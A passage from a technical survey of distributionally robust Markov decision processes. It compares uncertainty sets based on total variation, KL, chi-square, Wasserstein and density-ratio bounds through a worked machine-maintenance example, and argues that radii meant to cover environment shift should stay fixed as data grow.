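$$\frac{q(s')}{p(s')} = 1 - \sqrt{\rho}\;\frac{v(s')-\mu}{\sigma},$$

so the adversary reduces each state's probability in proportion to how far its value lies above the mean.

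This simple answer, $\mu - \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$, fails when the radius is large, because the ratio becomes negative for the most valuable states. For the broken machine, a radius of 4 would put the worst-case expectation below the value of being broken, which is impossible. Chen and colleagues give a dual form that remains correct. It caps the values at $\alpha$, computes the mean minus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the capped values, and takes the largest result over all $\alpha$ between the lowest and highest value. An equivalent version appears in Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*:

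$$\max_{\tau}\left\{\tau - \sqrt{(1+\rho)\sum_{s'} p(s')\,\max(\tau - v(s'),0)^2}\right\}.$$

When the maximising $\tau$ lies above the lowest value, the worst-case probability of each $s'$ is proportional to $p(s')\max(\tau - v(s'),0)$, so states with value $\tau$ or more get zero probability.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{s'} q(s')\ln\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}.$$

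Its worst case is an exponential tilt. For a positive number $\eta$, called the temperature, define

$$q_\eta(s') = \frac{p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\eta}}{Z_\eta}, \qquad Z_\eta = \sum_{s'} p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\eta}.$$

The tilt raises the probability of low-value next states relative to high-value ones, and does so more strongly at low temperatures. To derive the dual form, take any $q$ that gives probability only to states with positive $p(s')$, and compare it with the tilted distribution. Since $\ln(q_\eta/p) = -v/\eta - \ln Z_\eta$,

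$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\eta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{s'} q(s')v(s') + \ln Z_\eta.$$

Multiplying by $\eta$ and rearranging gives

$$\sum_{s'} q(s')v(s') + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\eta\ln Z_\eta + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\eta).$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = q_\eta$. If $q$ is within the radius, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is at most $\rho$, and therefore

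$$\sum_{s'} q(s')v(s') \;\ge\; -\eta\ln Z_\eta - \eta\rho \qquad\text{for every } \eta > 0.$$

We still need to show that some temperature makes this bound exact, which requires $q$ to be the tilted distribution and its divergence from $p$ to equal $\rho$. At a very high temperature there is almost no tilt, so the divergence is close to zero. Lowering the temperature increases the divergence continuously, because its derivative with respect to $1/\eta$ is $1/\eta$ times the variance of $v$ under $q_\eta$. As the temperature approaches zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the lowest-value states that $p$ allows. If these have total probability $p_0$ under $p$, the divergence approaches $\ln(1/p_0)$.

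For any radius below $\ln(1/p_0)$, exactly one temperature therefore gives a divergence of $\rho$. For a larger radius, the adversary can move all the probability to the least valuable possible states, and the bound approaches their value as the temperature approaches zero. Both cases give

$$\min_{q} \sum_{s'} q(s')v(s') = \sup_{\eta>0}\left\{-\eta\ln\sum_{s'} p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\eta} - \eta\rho\right\}.$$

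The data enter only through the average of $e^{-v/\eta}$ under the nominal distribution, which makes this formula a natural starting point for estimation.

For the working machine with a radius of 0.0444, the best temperature is 2.07. The tilt multiplies the odds of a breakdown by 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4, so the probability that the machine keeps working falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

The order of the two distributions matters, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* also covers the reversed divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. When $p$ consists of observed frequencies, a set based on the reversed divergence contains every distribution under which the likelihood of the data meets a chosen threshold. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used such sets in their 2013 paper on robust Markov decision processes.

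### Wasserstein distance

To use Wasserstein distance, the modeller must supply a distance $d(x,y)$ between states. If we picture $p$ as piles of sand on the states, the order-one distance $W_1(q,p)$ is the least total work needed to turn $p$ into $q$, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it moves. Xu and colleagues also allow a power of $d$, which gives long moves more weight.

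Huang and colleagues give the dual form for order one:

$$\min_q \sum_{s'} q(s')v(s') = \max_{\eta\ge 0}\left\{\sum_{x} p(x)\,\min_{y}\big[v(y) + \eta\, d(x,y)\big] - \eta\rho\right\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a penalty per unit of distance. The adversary moves probability at $x$ to the state $y$ with the lowest sum of its value and $\eta$ times its distance from $x$, which may be $x$ itself. The maximising $\eta$ is the one at which the adversary uses up the radius. If two destinations tie for the lowest sum, the adversary may have to split the probability between them.

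When all pairs of different states are at distance 1, the inner minimum is $\min(v(x), v_{\min}+\eta)$. Setting $\tau = v_{\min}+\eta$ then gives the total variation formula. If the machine's two states are one unit apart, its robust value under a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 is therefore 7.19, the same as under total variation. If the modeller sets the distance to two units instead, the same radius allows only half as much probability to move, and the robust value is 7.89.

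### Density-ratio bounds

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, limit how much any single probability may change by a factor $\Lambda \ge 1$:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{q(s')}{p(s')} \le \Lambda.$$

A factor of 1 means no shift, and the analyst may choose a different factor for each state and action. The idea comes from causal inference, where a similar bound limits the influence of variables missing from the data.

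The worst-case expectation mixes the ordinary mean with conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average over the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes:

$$\min_q \sum_{s'} q(s')v(s') = \frac{1}{\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_p[v] + \left(1-\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)\mathrm{CVaR}_{\tau}(v), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{1+\Lambda}.$$

This follows from splitting $q$ in two. Since every ratio is at least $1/\Lambda$, one can write $q = \frac{1}{\Lambda}p + (1-\frac{1}{\Lambda})u$, where $u$ is also a probability distribution. The upper limit on $q$ then becomes an upper limit on $u$:

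$$\frac{u(s')}{p(s')} \le \frac{\Lambda - 1/\Lambda}{1-1/\Lambda} = 1+\Lambda.$$

The lowest expectation under $u$ is therefore CVaR at level $\tau$, whose reweighting limit is $1/\tau = 1+\Lambda$. A one-number dual form of CVaR completes the calculation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(v) = \max_b\left\{b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_p[\max(b-v,0)]\right\}.$$

With $\Lambda=2$, the worst case doubles the probability of the worst third of outcomes and halves that of the other two thirds. If a state lies on the boundary, its probability is split between the two groups. For the working machine, the worst third consists of the 0.1 probability of a breakdown and 0.233 of the 0.9 probability of continuing to work, so the probability of continuing to work falls from 0.9 to 0.8. For the broken machine, the worst third consists entirely of staying broken, and the probability of repair falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

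The estimator that Bennett and colleagues build on this identity does not need a table of transition frequencies.

### Which shifts each set can contain

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review of the field, names two ways the set of possible outcomes can change. "Popping" gives positive probability to an outcome that had none, and "suppressing" removes all probability from an outcome that had some.

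KL, chi-square and density-ratio sets never allow popping, which means giving positive probability to an outcome whose nominal probability is zero. If the adversary gives probability 0.01 to an outcome with nominal probability $p$ close to zero, the chi-square divergence is about $0.01^2/p$ and the KL divergence contains the term $0.01\ln(0.01/p)$. Both grow without limit as $p$ falls to zero. A density-ratio bound allows the outcome a probability of at most $\Lambda p$, which is zero when $p$ is zero. Total variation sets can allow popping because the same change gives a distance of only 0.01, including the loss of probability elsewhere. Some papers restrict total variation sets to outcomes with positive nominal probability, in which case $v_{\min}$ in the dual form covers only those outcomes.

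Suppose the machine model also has a third state, "destroyed", to represent a fire. This state earns nothing and lasts forever, and the nominal kernel never leads there from the other two states. The robust values under KL, chi-square and density-ratio constraints do not change. Under total variation with radius 0.1, the adversary now destroys the machine with probability 0.1 every day instead of breaking it, and the robust value from the working state drops from 7.19 to 4.52.

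Under Wasserstein distance, the effect depends on how far the destroyed state is from the working and broken states, which stay one unit apart. If the destroyed state is 10 units from both, the adversary does better by causing ordinary breakdowns, and the robust value stays at 7.19. If it is 2 units from both, the adversary gives destruction a probability of 0.05, and the robust value falls to 5.93.

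Whether to allow popping depends on what the owner knows about the new hall. If a fire is impossible there, 4.52 is needlessly low. If the old hall had sprinklers and the new one does not, a KL set of any radius leaves out fire, the main danger. A KL set centred on observed frequencies likewise leaves out any next state that is possible but absent from the records.

The problem is most severe when the nominal environment is deterministic. If a simulator always stops a robot exactly 50 centimetres from its starting point, a KL, chi-square or density-ratio set around that outcome contains nothing else, however large the radius, so the robust value equals the nominal one. If the real floor has more friction and the robot stops at 49 centimetres, the shift has infinite KL divergence and a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible, but a Wasserstein distance of 1 centimetre. A total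 variation set large enough to include this shift also includes a jump to the worst state in the model.

The shape of the worst-case distribution can also be a reason to prefer one distance over another. In a numerical test on inventory demand, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found that a set based on the reversed KL divergence (which it calls Burg entropy) produced a worst-case distribution with gaps between its possible outcomes, while the Wasserstein set produced a more realistic one. But demand levels have a natural order and spacing, so the benefit may not carry over to problems where the modeller has to invent the distances, such as those between a patient's recorded conditions.

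The sets also differ in whether the worst case can remove a valuable outcome entirely. This can happen under total variation, chi-square or Wasserstein distance. A density-ratio bound prevents it, because every probability must keep at least $1/\Lambda$ of its original size. Under KL, it happens only once the radius reaches $\ln(1/p_0)$, which is 0.69 for the broken machine.

### Equal radii do not mean equal shifts

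A radius of 0.1 gives a different robust value under each distance. For the original two-state machine starting in the working state, the value is 7.19 under total variation, 6.99 under chi-square, and 6.04 under KL.

One might try to make the distances comparable by choosing each radius so that a working machine can fall to exactly 0.8. The distances still disagree about the broken machine:

| Distance | Radius or bound | Chance of staying in work | Chance of repair | Robust value, working | Robust value, broken |
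|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.19 | 5.63 |
| Wasserstein, states 1 apart | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.19 | 5.63 |
| KL | 0.0444 | 0.8 | 0.352 | 6.98 | 5.31 |
| Chi-square | 0.111 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 6.90 | 5.17 |
| Density ratio | 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 6.44 | 4.46 |

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain much of this pattern by studying how fast the worst-case expectation moves away from the nominal one as the radius grows from zero. For total variation, the gap is the radius times the difference between the best and worst outcomes. For smooth divergences such as KL and chi-square, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcomes times the square root of the radius.

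The range of next-state values equals the cost of a breakdown from both machine states, but the standard deviation differs. It is 0.3 times that cost for the working machine, which has a 0.9 chance of working tomorrow, and 0.5 times for the broken one, whose chance is 0.5. A KL or chi-square set therefore allows a larger shift where the nominal outcome is more uncertain. For chi-square, the shifts are exactly proportional to the standard deviations, at 0.1 for the working machine and 0.167 for the broken one. Chen and colleagues describe the same contrast geometrically. Total variation sets have almost the same shape whatever the nominal distribution, while chi-square sets change shape with it. This difference also affects how many samples an accurate estimate needs.

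Because of the square root, a KL radius that looks negligible may still cause a noticeable loss. Cutting a small KL radius to a quarter only halves the loss from a single transition, whereas the same cut to a total variation radius reduces that loss to a quarter.

Gotoh and colleagues suggest choosing the distance according to the kind of sensitivity to be controlled. In the machine example, the choice depends on what the owner believes about the new hall. If no daily probability will change by more than 10 percentage points, total variation fits. If dust could double the risk of a breakdown and halve the chance of a repair, a density ratio of 2 is closer to that belief. The owner would then count on a value of 6.44 instead of 7.19.

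### A penalty instead of a radius

A hard radius allows every kernel inside it at no cost and forbids all others. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, compare this with a penalised formulation, which the literature also calls regularised or soft. The adversary may choose any distribution but pays $\beta$ for each unit of divergence, and the payment counts towards the policy's score. They work with a fixed number of steps. In the discounted setting, the penalised value of a fixed policy satisfies

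$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q}\left\{\sum_{s'} q(s')V(s') + \beta\, D\big(q, P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right\}\right].$$

For KL, the identity used to derive the dual form solves the inner problem directly, without a search over temperatures. The minimum is $-\beta\ln\sum p(s')e^{-V(s')/\beta}$, and the adversary attains it by tilting the nominal distribution at temperature $\beta$.

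This also explains why a fixed penalty implies a different radius in each state. With a hard radius, the temperature changes from state to state so that the divergence stays at $\rho$. In the machine example with a KL radius of 0.0444, the temperature is 2.07 in the working state and 2.75 in the broken one. A penalty fixes the temperature, so the divergence varies. With $\beta = 2.08$, the adversary again lowers the chance of staying in the working state to 0.8, but it lowers the chance of repair to 0.31. The implied KL radius is 0.044 in the working state and 0.076 in the broken one.

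For a mild tilt, the implied radius is roughly the variance of the next state's value divided by $2\beta^2$. The adversary therefore changes the nominal distribution most where the next state's value varies most, and not at all where all next states have the same value. This makes the implied radii depend on the rewards, the discount factor and the policy. Under a hard radius, doubling all rewards doubles the robust value and leaves the worst-case kernel unchanged. With a penalty, it moves the worst-case kernel further from the nominal one unless $\beta$ also doubles.

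A penalised value is also harder to interpret than a robust value, because it includes the adversary's penalty as well as the policy's return. For the working machine it is 7.79, but the policy earns only 6.77 under the kernel that the adversary chooses, and the penalty makes up the difference. Under any kernel, the policy earns at least the penalised value minus $\beta$ times the expected discounted sum of the divergences along the trajectory. If the KL divergence is at most 0.0444 in both states, the deduction is at most $2.08 \times 0.0444 \times 9 = 0.83$, which guarantees a return of 6.96. The exact robust value for that radius is slightly higher, at 6.98, because it uses the best temperature for each state.

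With total variation, a penalty behaves quite differently from a radius. The inner minimum becomes the nominal expectation of $\min(V(s'), V_{\min}+\beta)$, because the adversary moves all the probability away from any state worth more than $\beta$ above the worst one. In the two-state machine, a breakdown lowers the nominal value by 1.5625, so a penalty above that produces no shift. Any penalty below it makes the machine certain to be broken the next day, with implied radii of 0.9 and 0.5. A shift of 0.1 is among the worst cases only when the penalty is exactly 1.5625, since all shifts toward a breakdown then give the same penalized value.

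Penalties are attractive mainly because they simplify computation. He and colleagues point out that the penalised problem has a closed-form solution for total variation and KL, whereas a hard radius requires a one-dimensional search for each state and action at every step. In their experiments on a small simulated decision process, policies trained with penalties performed much like those trained with hard radii when the environment changed.

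## Why the radius must not shrink as data accumulate

So far the machine's owner has known the nominal kernel exactly. In practice the owner has only records, and as they accumulate, the observed frequencies approach the nominal probabilities. If the owner is about to move the machine, the uncertainty set should not shrink as this happens, because its guarantee can then become less reliable as the records grow. Many published methods do shrink the set, which is right if the machine stays where it is.

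### Two purposes for the same set

The robust Bellman equation works in the same way whatever the reason for the radius, and researchers choose radii for two quite different reasons.

An uncertainty set can account for sampling error or for intrinsic environment shift. For sampling error, the analyst centres the set on the observed frequencies and makes it large enough to contain the nominal kernel with, say, 95% probability. This is a confidence set, and with more data a smaller radius gives the same confidence. For environment shift, the set has to contain the deployment kernel, and its radius reflects how much the deployment environment may differ from the nominal one. We call this a shift set.

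*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for statistical decisions in general. It calls the problem overfitting when the observed sample differs from the distribution that generated it, and distributional shift when that distribution differs from the one in which the decision will apply. It describes robust optimisation as addressing both.

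You therefore can't tell a method's purpose from its name. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses sets whose size reflects the uncertainty from a finite sample. *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats the future environment as a perturbation of the training environment. Yang and colleagues include both purposes in one paper. Their example of two hospitals is a clear case of environment shift, but they also present robust decision processes as a way to make solutions less sensitive to errors in the estimated model.

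### The argument

Records from the nominal environment give information only about the nominal kernel. In the new hall, the probabilities of staying in work and of repair may be 0.9 and 0.5, as in the old hall, or they may be 0.8 and 0.4. The old hall's records are equally likely in either case, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. A method that returns about 8.59 when the new hall matches the old one will also return about 8.59 when it doesn't, although the machine then earns 7.19. A guarantee that holds in both cases therefore cannot exceed 7.19, even with unlimited records.

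The robust value provides such a figure if the deployment kernel belongs to the uncertainty set. If the kernel lies outside the set, the definition guarantees nothing. The figure may still hold, for instance if the new hall is cleaner than the old one or differs only in states that the policy never reaches.

If the radius tends to zero, this condition eventually fails for every deployment kernel that differs from the nominal one. If $d$ is the distance between the two, a set centred on the nominal kernel excludes the deployment kernel once the radius is below $d$. A set centred on the estimated kernel also eventually excludes it. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the estimate to the deployment kernel is at least $d$ minus the estimation error, and this error tends to zero as data accumulate.

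The conclusion also holds for KL and chi-square divergence, although neither obeys the triangle inequality. By Pinsker's inequality, any distribution within a KL radius of $\rho$ is within a total variation distance of $\sqrt{\rho/2}$. Chi-square divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so the same bound applies to it. Both kinds of set therefore shrink to their centre as the radius goes to zero.

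The most explicit statement of this point comes from outside reinforcement learning, in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies decisions that minimize the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein set around the observed data. It observes that most existing guarantees require the radius to vanish as the sample grows, and that this in effect turns the method into a remedy for overfitting. Some of those guarantees use a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ observations, and others use one that shrinks more slowly when each observation has many components.

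They then bound the excess loss in the target environment directly. One term of the bound is

$$L \cdot \inf_{P \in \mathcal{B}(P_S,\,r)} d_W(P, P_T),$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the source and target distributions, $\mathcal{B}(P_S, r)$ is the set of distributions within Wasserstein distance $r$ of the source, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the data. This term is zero only once the radius covers the target. At a radius of zero it equals $L$ times the whole distance between source and target, which is also what the bound for ordinary, non-robust learning contains. A second term grows with the radius and represents the cost of caution. Many earlier bounds contained only a cost of this kind, so a larger radius could only make them worse, and an analyst who relied on them would have had no reason to keep the radius away from zero.

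### A shrinking radius on the machine

Suppose the new hall really has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, which are 0.1 below the old ones. A machine that starts out working will earn 7.19 there. The analyst has $n$ recorded transitions out of each state and uses a total variation radius of $1/\sqrt{n}$. To isolate the effect of the radius, let the observed frequencies equal the nominal probabilities exactly. The formula $8.59375 - 14.0625\,\rho$ then gives the computed value:

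| Transitions from each state | Radius | Computed value | Value in the new hall | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 5.78 | 7.19 | −1.41 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 7.19 | 7.19 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 7.89 | 7.19 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 8.45 | 7.19 | 1.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 8.58 | 7.19 | 1.39 |

At 100 transitions the computed value is correct, but only because the radius happens to equal the true shift. With more data the radius shrinks below the shift, and the owner overestimates what the machine will earn. The error approaches 1.41, the full effect of the move, so the forecast is worse with a million transitions than with 100.

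Sampling error hardly changes this. With 10,000 transitions, the observed frequency of staying in work has a standard deviation of 0.003. A set of radius 0.01 could include the new hall's 0.8 only if that frequency were 0.81 or less, which is at least 30 standard deviations below its expected value.

A larger constant in the radius only postpones the failure. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) derives a total variation radius for which the set contains the nominal kernel with a chosen probability. For the machine's two states, a single action and 95% confidence, the radius is $2.96/\sqrt{n}$. This set stops covering the new hall after 876 transitions. If the new hall differed from the old one by only 0.01, the set would cover it until about 87,600 transitions, but the owner would lose only 0.14 from such a small shift. As the radius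 shrinks, the set therefore stops covering the larger and more harmful shifts first.

### What the estimate should converge to

One might object that a good estimate ought to approach the truth as data accumulate, and that a fixed radius prevents this. But an estimate with a fixed radius does converge. Write $\hat V_{n,\rho}$ for the robust value computed from $n$ transitions per state with radius $\rho$. In a finite model and with the distances considered here,

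$$\hat V_{n,\rho} \to V^\pi_{\mathrm{rob},\rho} \quad\text{for fixed } \rho, \qquad\qquad \hat V_{n,\rho_n} \to V^\pi \quad\text{if } \rho_n \to 0.$$

The limit on the left is the robust value at the chosen radius, which is 7.19 for the machine. The limit on the right is the nominal value, 8.59, which is what the machine earns in the old hall.

More data still improves the estimate when the radius is fixed. With a radius of 0.1, the standard deviation of the plug-in estimate falls from about 0.36 at 100 transitions per state to 0.036 at 10,000 and 0.004 at a million. More records make the owner surer of the worst case within 0.1 of the old hall, but they don't help the owner estimate how large the shift is likely to be.

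Work on environment shift keeps the radius fixed, so more data make the estimate more accurate without changing what it measures. In *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) consider one-time decisions, such as which offer to send to a customer. They note that much of the literature on robust optimisation uses it to prevent overfitting, not to deal with shifts. They fix a KL radius and prove that their estimate approaches the robust value at that radius, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples. For sequential decisions, Zhou and colleagues likewise estimate a given policy's robust value and bound the error from a finite sample.

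Blanchet, Si and colleagues also explain that they don't judge a learned policy by its worst-case regret over the set because that regret does not converge to zero, even with unlimited data. This is the same limit on what can be learned from the records. Even someone who knows the old environment perfectly can't choose a single policy that is best in every environment the new one might turn out to be.

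### When a shrinking radius is right

If the owner leaves the machine in the old hall, the deployment kernel is the nominal kernel, and sampling error is the only reason for caution. The uncertainty set should then shrink as data accumulate. With the radius of $2.96/\sqrt{n}$, and again with observed frequencies equal to the nominal probabilities, the computed value is 4.43 at 100 transitions, 8.18 at 10,000 and 8.55 at a million, approaching the true value of 8.59 from below. With a fixed radius of 0.1, it would stay at 7.19 however much data the owner collected.

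This is the setting of the percentile criterion, which *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) presents in a Bayesian form. The analyst treats the unknown kernel as random, with a distribution that reflects the data, and looks for a policy and a number $y$ such that

$$\Pr\big(\text{the policy's return is at least } y\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

with $y$ as large as possible. A $\delta$ of zero gives the worst case, and 0.5 gives the median. For a policy that is already fixed, $y$ is simply a percentile of its value. The paper describes $\delta$ as a limit on the probability that the policy falls short of $y$ when deployed. That description is accurate if deployment takes place in the environment that the data came from, but the criterion contains no allowance for any other.

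Finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard, so researchers approximate it with robust decision processes. They build a rectangular set that contains the true kernel with high confidence and maximise the worst-case return over that set. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the quality of the policy depends mainly on the size of the set. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) finds that for a standard construction based on Hoeffding's inequality, the dataset must grow roughly with the square of the number of states to keep the same confidence.

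The approximation can be quite loose even for the machine. At 10,000 transitions per state, the fifth percentile of its value is about 8.53, but the 95% confidence set gives 8.18. The set gives a lower figure because it has to cover every direction in which the frequencies could be wrong, while the percentile accounts only for errors in the value. The gap disappears with more data, as both figures approach 8.59.

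Shrinking sets are also useful in offline reinforcement learning, where the analyst searches for a good policy using only existing records. By chance, a few of the actions that appear rarely in the records will look better than they are, and an ordinary search tends to pick these. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues discourage this by giving each state-action pair its own radius, which falls as the number of recorded visits $N(s,a)$ rises. For total variation, the radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. For KL and chi-square, it is of order $1/N(s,a)$, up to logarithmic factors, because these divergences behave like squared distances when the change is small. The set contains the nominal kernel with high probability, so the robust value is probably no higher than the nominal value, and an action with little data has to look good even in its worst case to be chosen.

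They tested the method on FrozenLake, a simulated task with 16 states in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The records came from a policy that acted optimally half the time and at random otherwise, so many actions were rare. Ordinary value iteration on the observed frequencies had not converged to the optimal policy after 100,000 samples, while the robust method learned it from about 4,000. When every state and action had the same number of samples, the ordinary method also succeeded, and it needed less data than the robust one.

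In these tests, the records came from the same environment in which the policy was judged. The "distribution shift" in the paper's subtitle refers to the coverage problem. The results are good evidence for shrinking the radius when it guards against scarce data, but they don't show what the radius should be when the environment changes. The same is true of *Achieving the Asymptotically Minimax Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xiong and Zou, 2024), which optimises over a set of statistically plausible kernels and proves that the resulting policy is nearly optimal in the original environment.

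### A radius with a fixed part and a shrinking part

An owner who moves the machine and has few records faces both problems. A fixed radius of 0.1 around the observed frequencies is slightly too small, even if the true shift is exactly 0.1. With 100 transitions per state, the set contains the new hall's transition probabilities only if neither observed frequency is above its nominal probability, which happens about 30% of the time. The estimated robust value is above the true 7.19 in roughly half of samples.

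*Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (2022) gives a general rule for this situation, again for decisions without later states. To cover the test distribution, the radius must be at least the distance between the training and test distributions plus a term that shrinks with the sample size. If the radius consists only of the shrinking term, any shift adds a separate term to the paper's error bound.

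Wang, Sun and Zou (2024), in *A Unified Principle of Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, apply the same idea to decision processes. Their set for each state and action is

$$\tilde{\mathcal P}_{s,a} = \left\{ q : D\big(q, \hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le R + \kappa_{s,a} \right\}.$$

$R$ accounts for the difference between the two environments and does not depend on the data, while $\kappa_{s,a}$ accounts for sampling error and falls as $N(s,a)$ grows. If the estimate is within $\kappa_{s,a}$ of the nominal distribution in total variation, then by the triangle inequality every distribution within $R$ of the nominal one is within $R + \kappa_{s,a}$ of the estimate. The set of radius $R + \kappa_{s,a}$ around the estimate therefore contains the intended shift set, so its robust value is a lower bound on the true robust value.

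For the machine with $R = 0.1$ and a confidence parameter of 0.05, their formula gives $\kappa = 1.92/\sqrt{n}$. If the observed frequencies equal the nominal ones, the computed value is 4.49 at 100 transitions, 6.92 at 10,000 and 7.16 at a million. It approaches 7.19 as $n$ grows, whereas the value for a radius that shrinks to zero approaches 8.59. However, 4.49 is very low compared with an estimate whose standard deviation is only 0.36.

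Wang, Sun and Zou also found the allowance too cautious, and they propose a smaller one proportional to $1/N(s,a)$. It gives better guarantees for the learned policy, but they point out that the computed value may no longer be below the true robust value. For the machine, the smaller allowance is $3.69/n$. At 100 transitions it lowers the estimate by 0.52, and the estimate is too high in about 8% of samples. At 10,000 transitions it lowers the estimate by only 0.005, against a standard deviation of 0.036, and the estimate is too high in about 44% of samples. The errors are small by then, but an owner who wants a lower bound at a stated confidence can't get it from this allowance.

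Chi-square and KL divergence do not satisfy the triangle inequality, so adding the two radii cannot be justified in the same way. The allowance must be derived by analyzing the error in the value, and for chi-square it depends on $R$ as well as on the number of visits.

Other methods correct separately for the shift and for scarce data. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) uses a KL set for the shift and subtracts a penalty from the robust value where samples are scarce. Another design starts from a confidence set and places a shift set around every kernel in it. With total variation and a separate limit for each state and action, the combined set contains exactly the same kernels as a single set of radius $R + \kappa_{s,a}$, since any distribution in the larger set can be reached by a step of at most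 $\kappa_{s,a}$ followed by one of at most $R$. The designs differ when the confidence set links several states, but Wang, Sun and Zou object that the calculation is then NP-hard in general. All of these methods let the allowance for scarce data shrink and keep the radius for the shift fixed.

The shrinking part depends on how often each state-action pair appears in the data, so it stays large for any action the behaviour policy never takes, no matter how much data there is.

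### What "fixed" allows

A fixed radius is one that doesn't depend on the sample size from the nominal environment. It can still change, and nobody has to know the true shift to choose it. Wang, Sun and Zou leave $R$ to experts who know the application, and those experts can revise it. For example, the owner might learn that the new hall has better air filters and reduce the radius from 0.1 to 0.05, which raises the robust value to 7.89. The table for the shrinking radius contains the same value at 400 transitions, but there the radius is smaller only because there are more records from the old hall.

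Data from other environments can also justify revising the radius. When records exist from several places, Blanchet, Si and colleagues suggest using the distances between them to estimate a plausible size for the next shift. The number of places then matters most. A million transitions from one hall are still only one example of a hall, so 1,000 transitions from each of 20 halls give the owner far more information about how much halls differ. The revised radius may be larger than the old one.

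A long record from a single hall may cover several environments, for example if dust levels change with the seasons. The pooled frequencies then converge to an average kernel, and a confidence set shrinks around that average even though the machine may never have run under it for a whole month. Separating the records by season would show the variation hidden by pooling. The argument for a fixed radius relied on the assumption that all the data come from one kernel, but here the data contain some evidence about shifts.

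Once the owner has enough records from the new hall, the set can be centred on the new frequencies, which makes the new hall the nominal environment. The radius then no longer needs to cover the move. If conditions in the new hall are stable, it only needs to allow for sampling error. If they are likely to change again, it also needs a fixed part for the next shift, and that part need not equal the previous one.

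### Radii that vary during training

Some training methods change the radius on purpose. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) starts with a small KL radius and raises it towards a target while the policy learns. Training with a large radius from the start can be unstable or produce overly cautious policies, while training with a small one leaves the policy fragile. In simulated control tasks, the schedule raised average returns under disturbances by 24.1% compared with fixed radii and simpler schedules.

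Their update for the radius $\rho_t$ at step $t$ is

$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t - \lambda\left[\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\eta_t + 2\alpha\,(\rho_t - \rho_{\mathrm{target}})\right],$$

where $\bar\eta_t$ is the average of the best temperatures in the KL dual form, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are positive settings. The term with $\bar\eta_t$ measures how fast the robust value falls as the radius grows, and it holds the radius back while the policy is still sensitive to shifts. The other term pulls the radius towards the target. The number of records from the nominal environment doesn't enter the formula.

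A schedule of this kind affects which policy comes out of training. Once the policy is fixed, the radius used to evaluate it should reflect the shift expected in deployment. It would be a mistake to take the last radius used in training instead. The two terms of the update balance at a radius of

$$\rho_{\mathrm{target}} - \frac{\gamma\,\bar\eta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)},$$

which is below the target whenever $\bar\eta$ is positive. Suppose a similar schedule for the machine aimed at a total variation radius of 0.1 and came to rest at 0.07, and that the resulting policy was daily service. At 0.07 its robust value is 7.61, but an owner who expects a shift of up to 0.1 should still count on 7.19.

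## Choosing the radius

The machine's owner has so far guarded against a shift of 0.1 without any particular reason for that number, and no number of records from the old hall can supply one. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call a principled choice of radius a long-standing open problem and say that the radius is often the most important modelling choice. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also notes that little theory guides this choice. Blanchet, Si and colleagues suggest two practical sources for the radius: data from other environments and the decision maker's budget.

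### Distances between past environments

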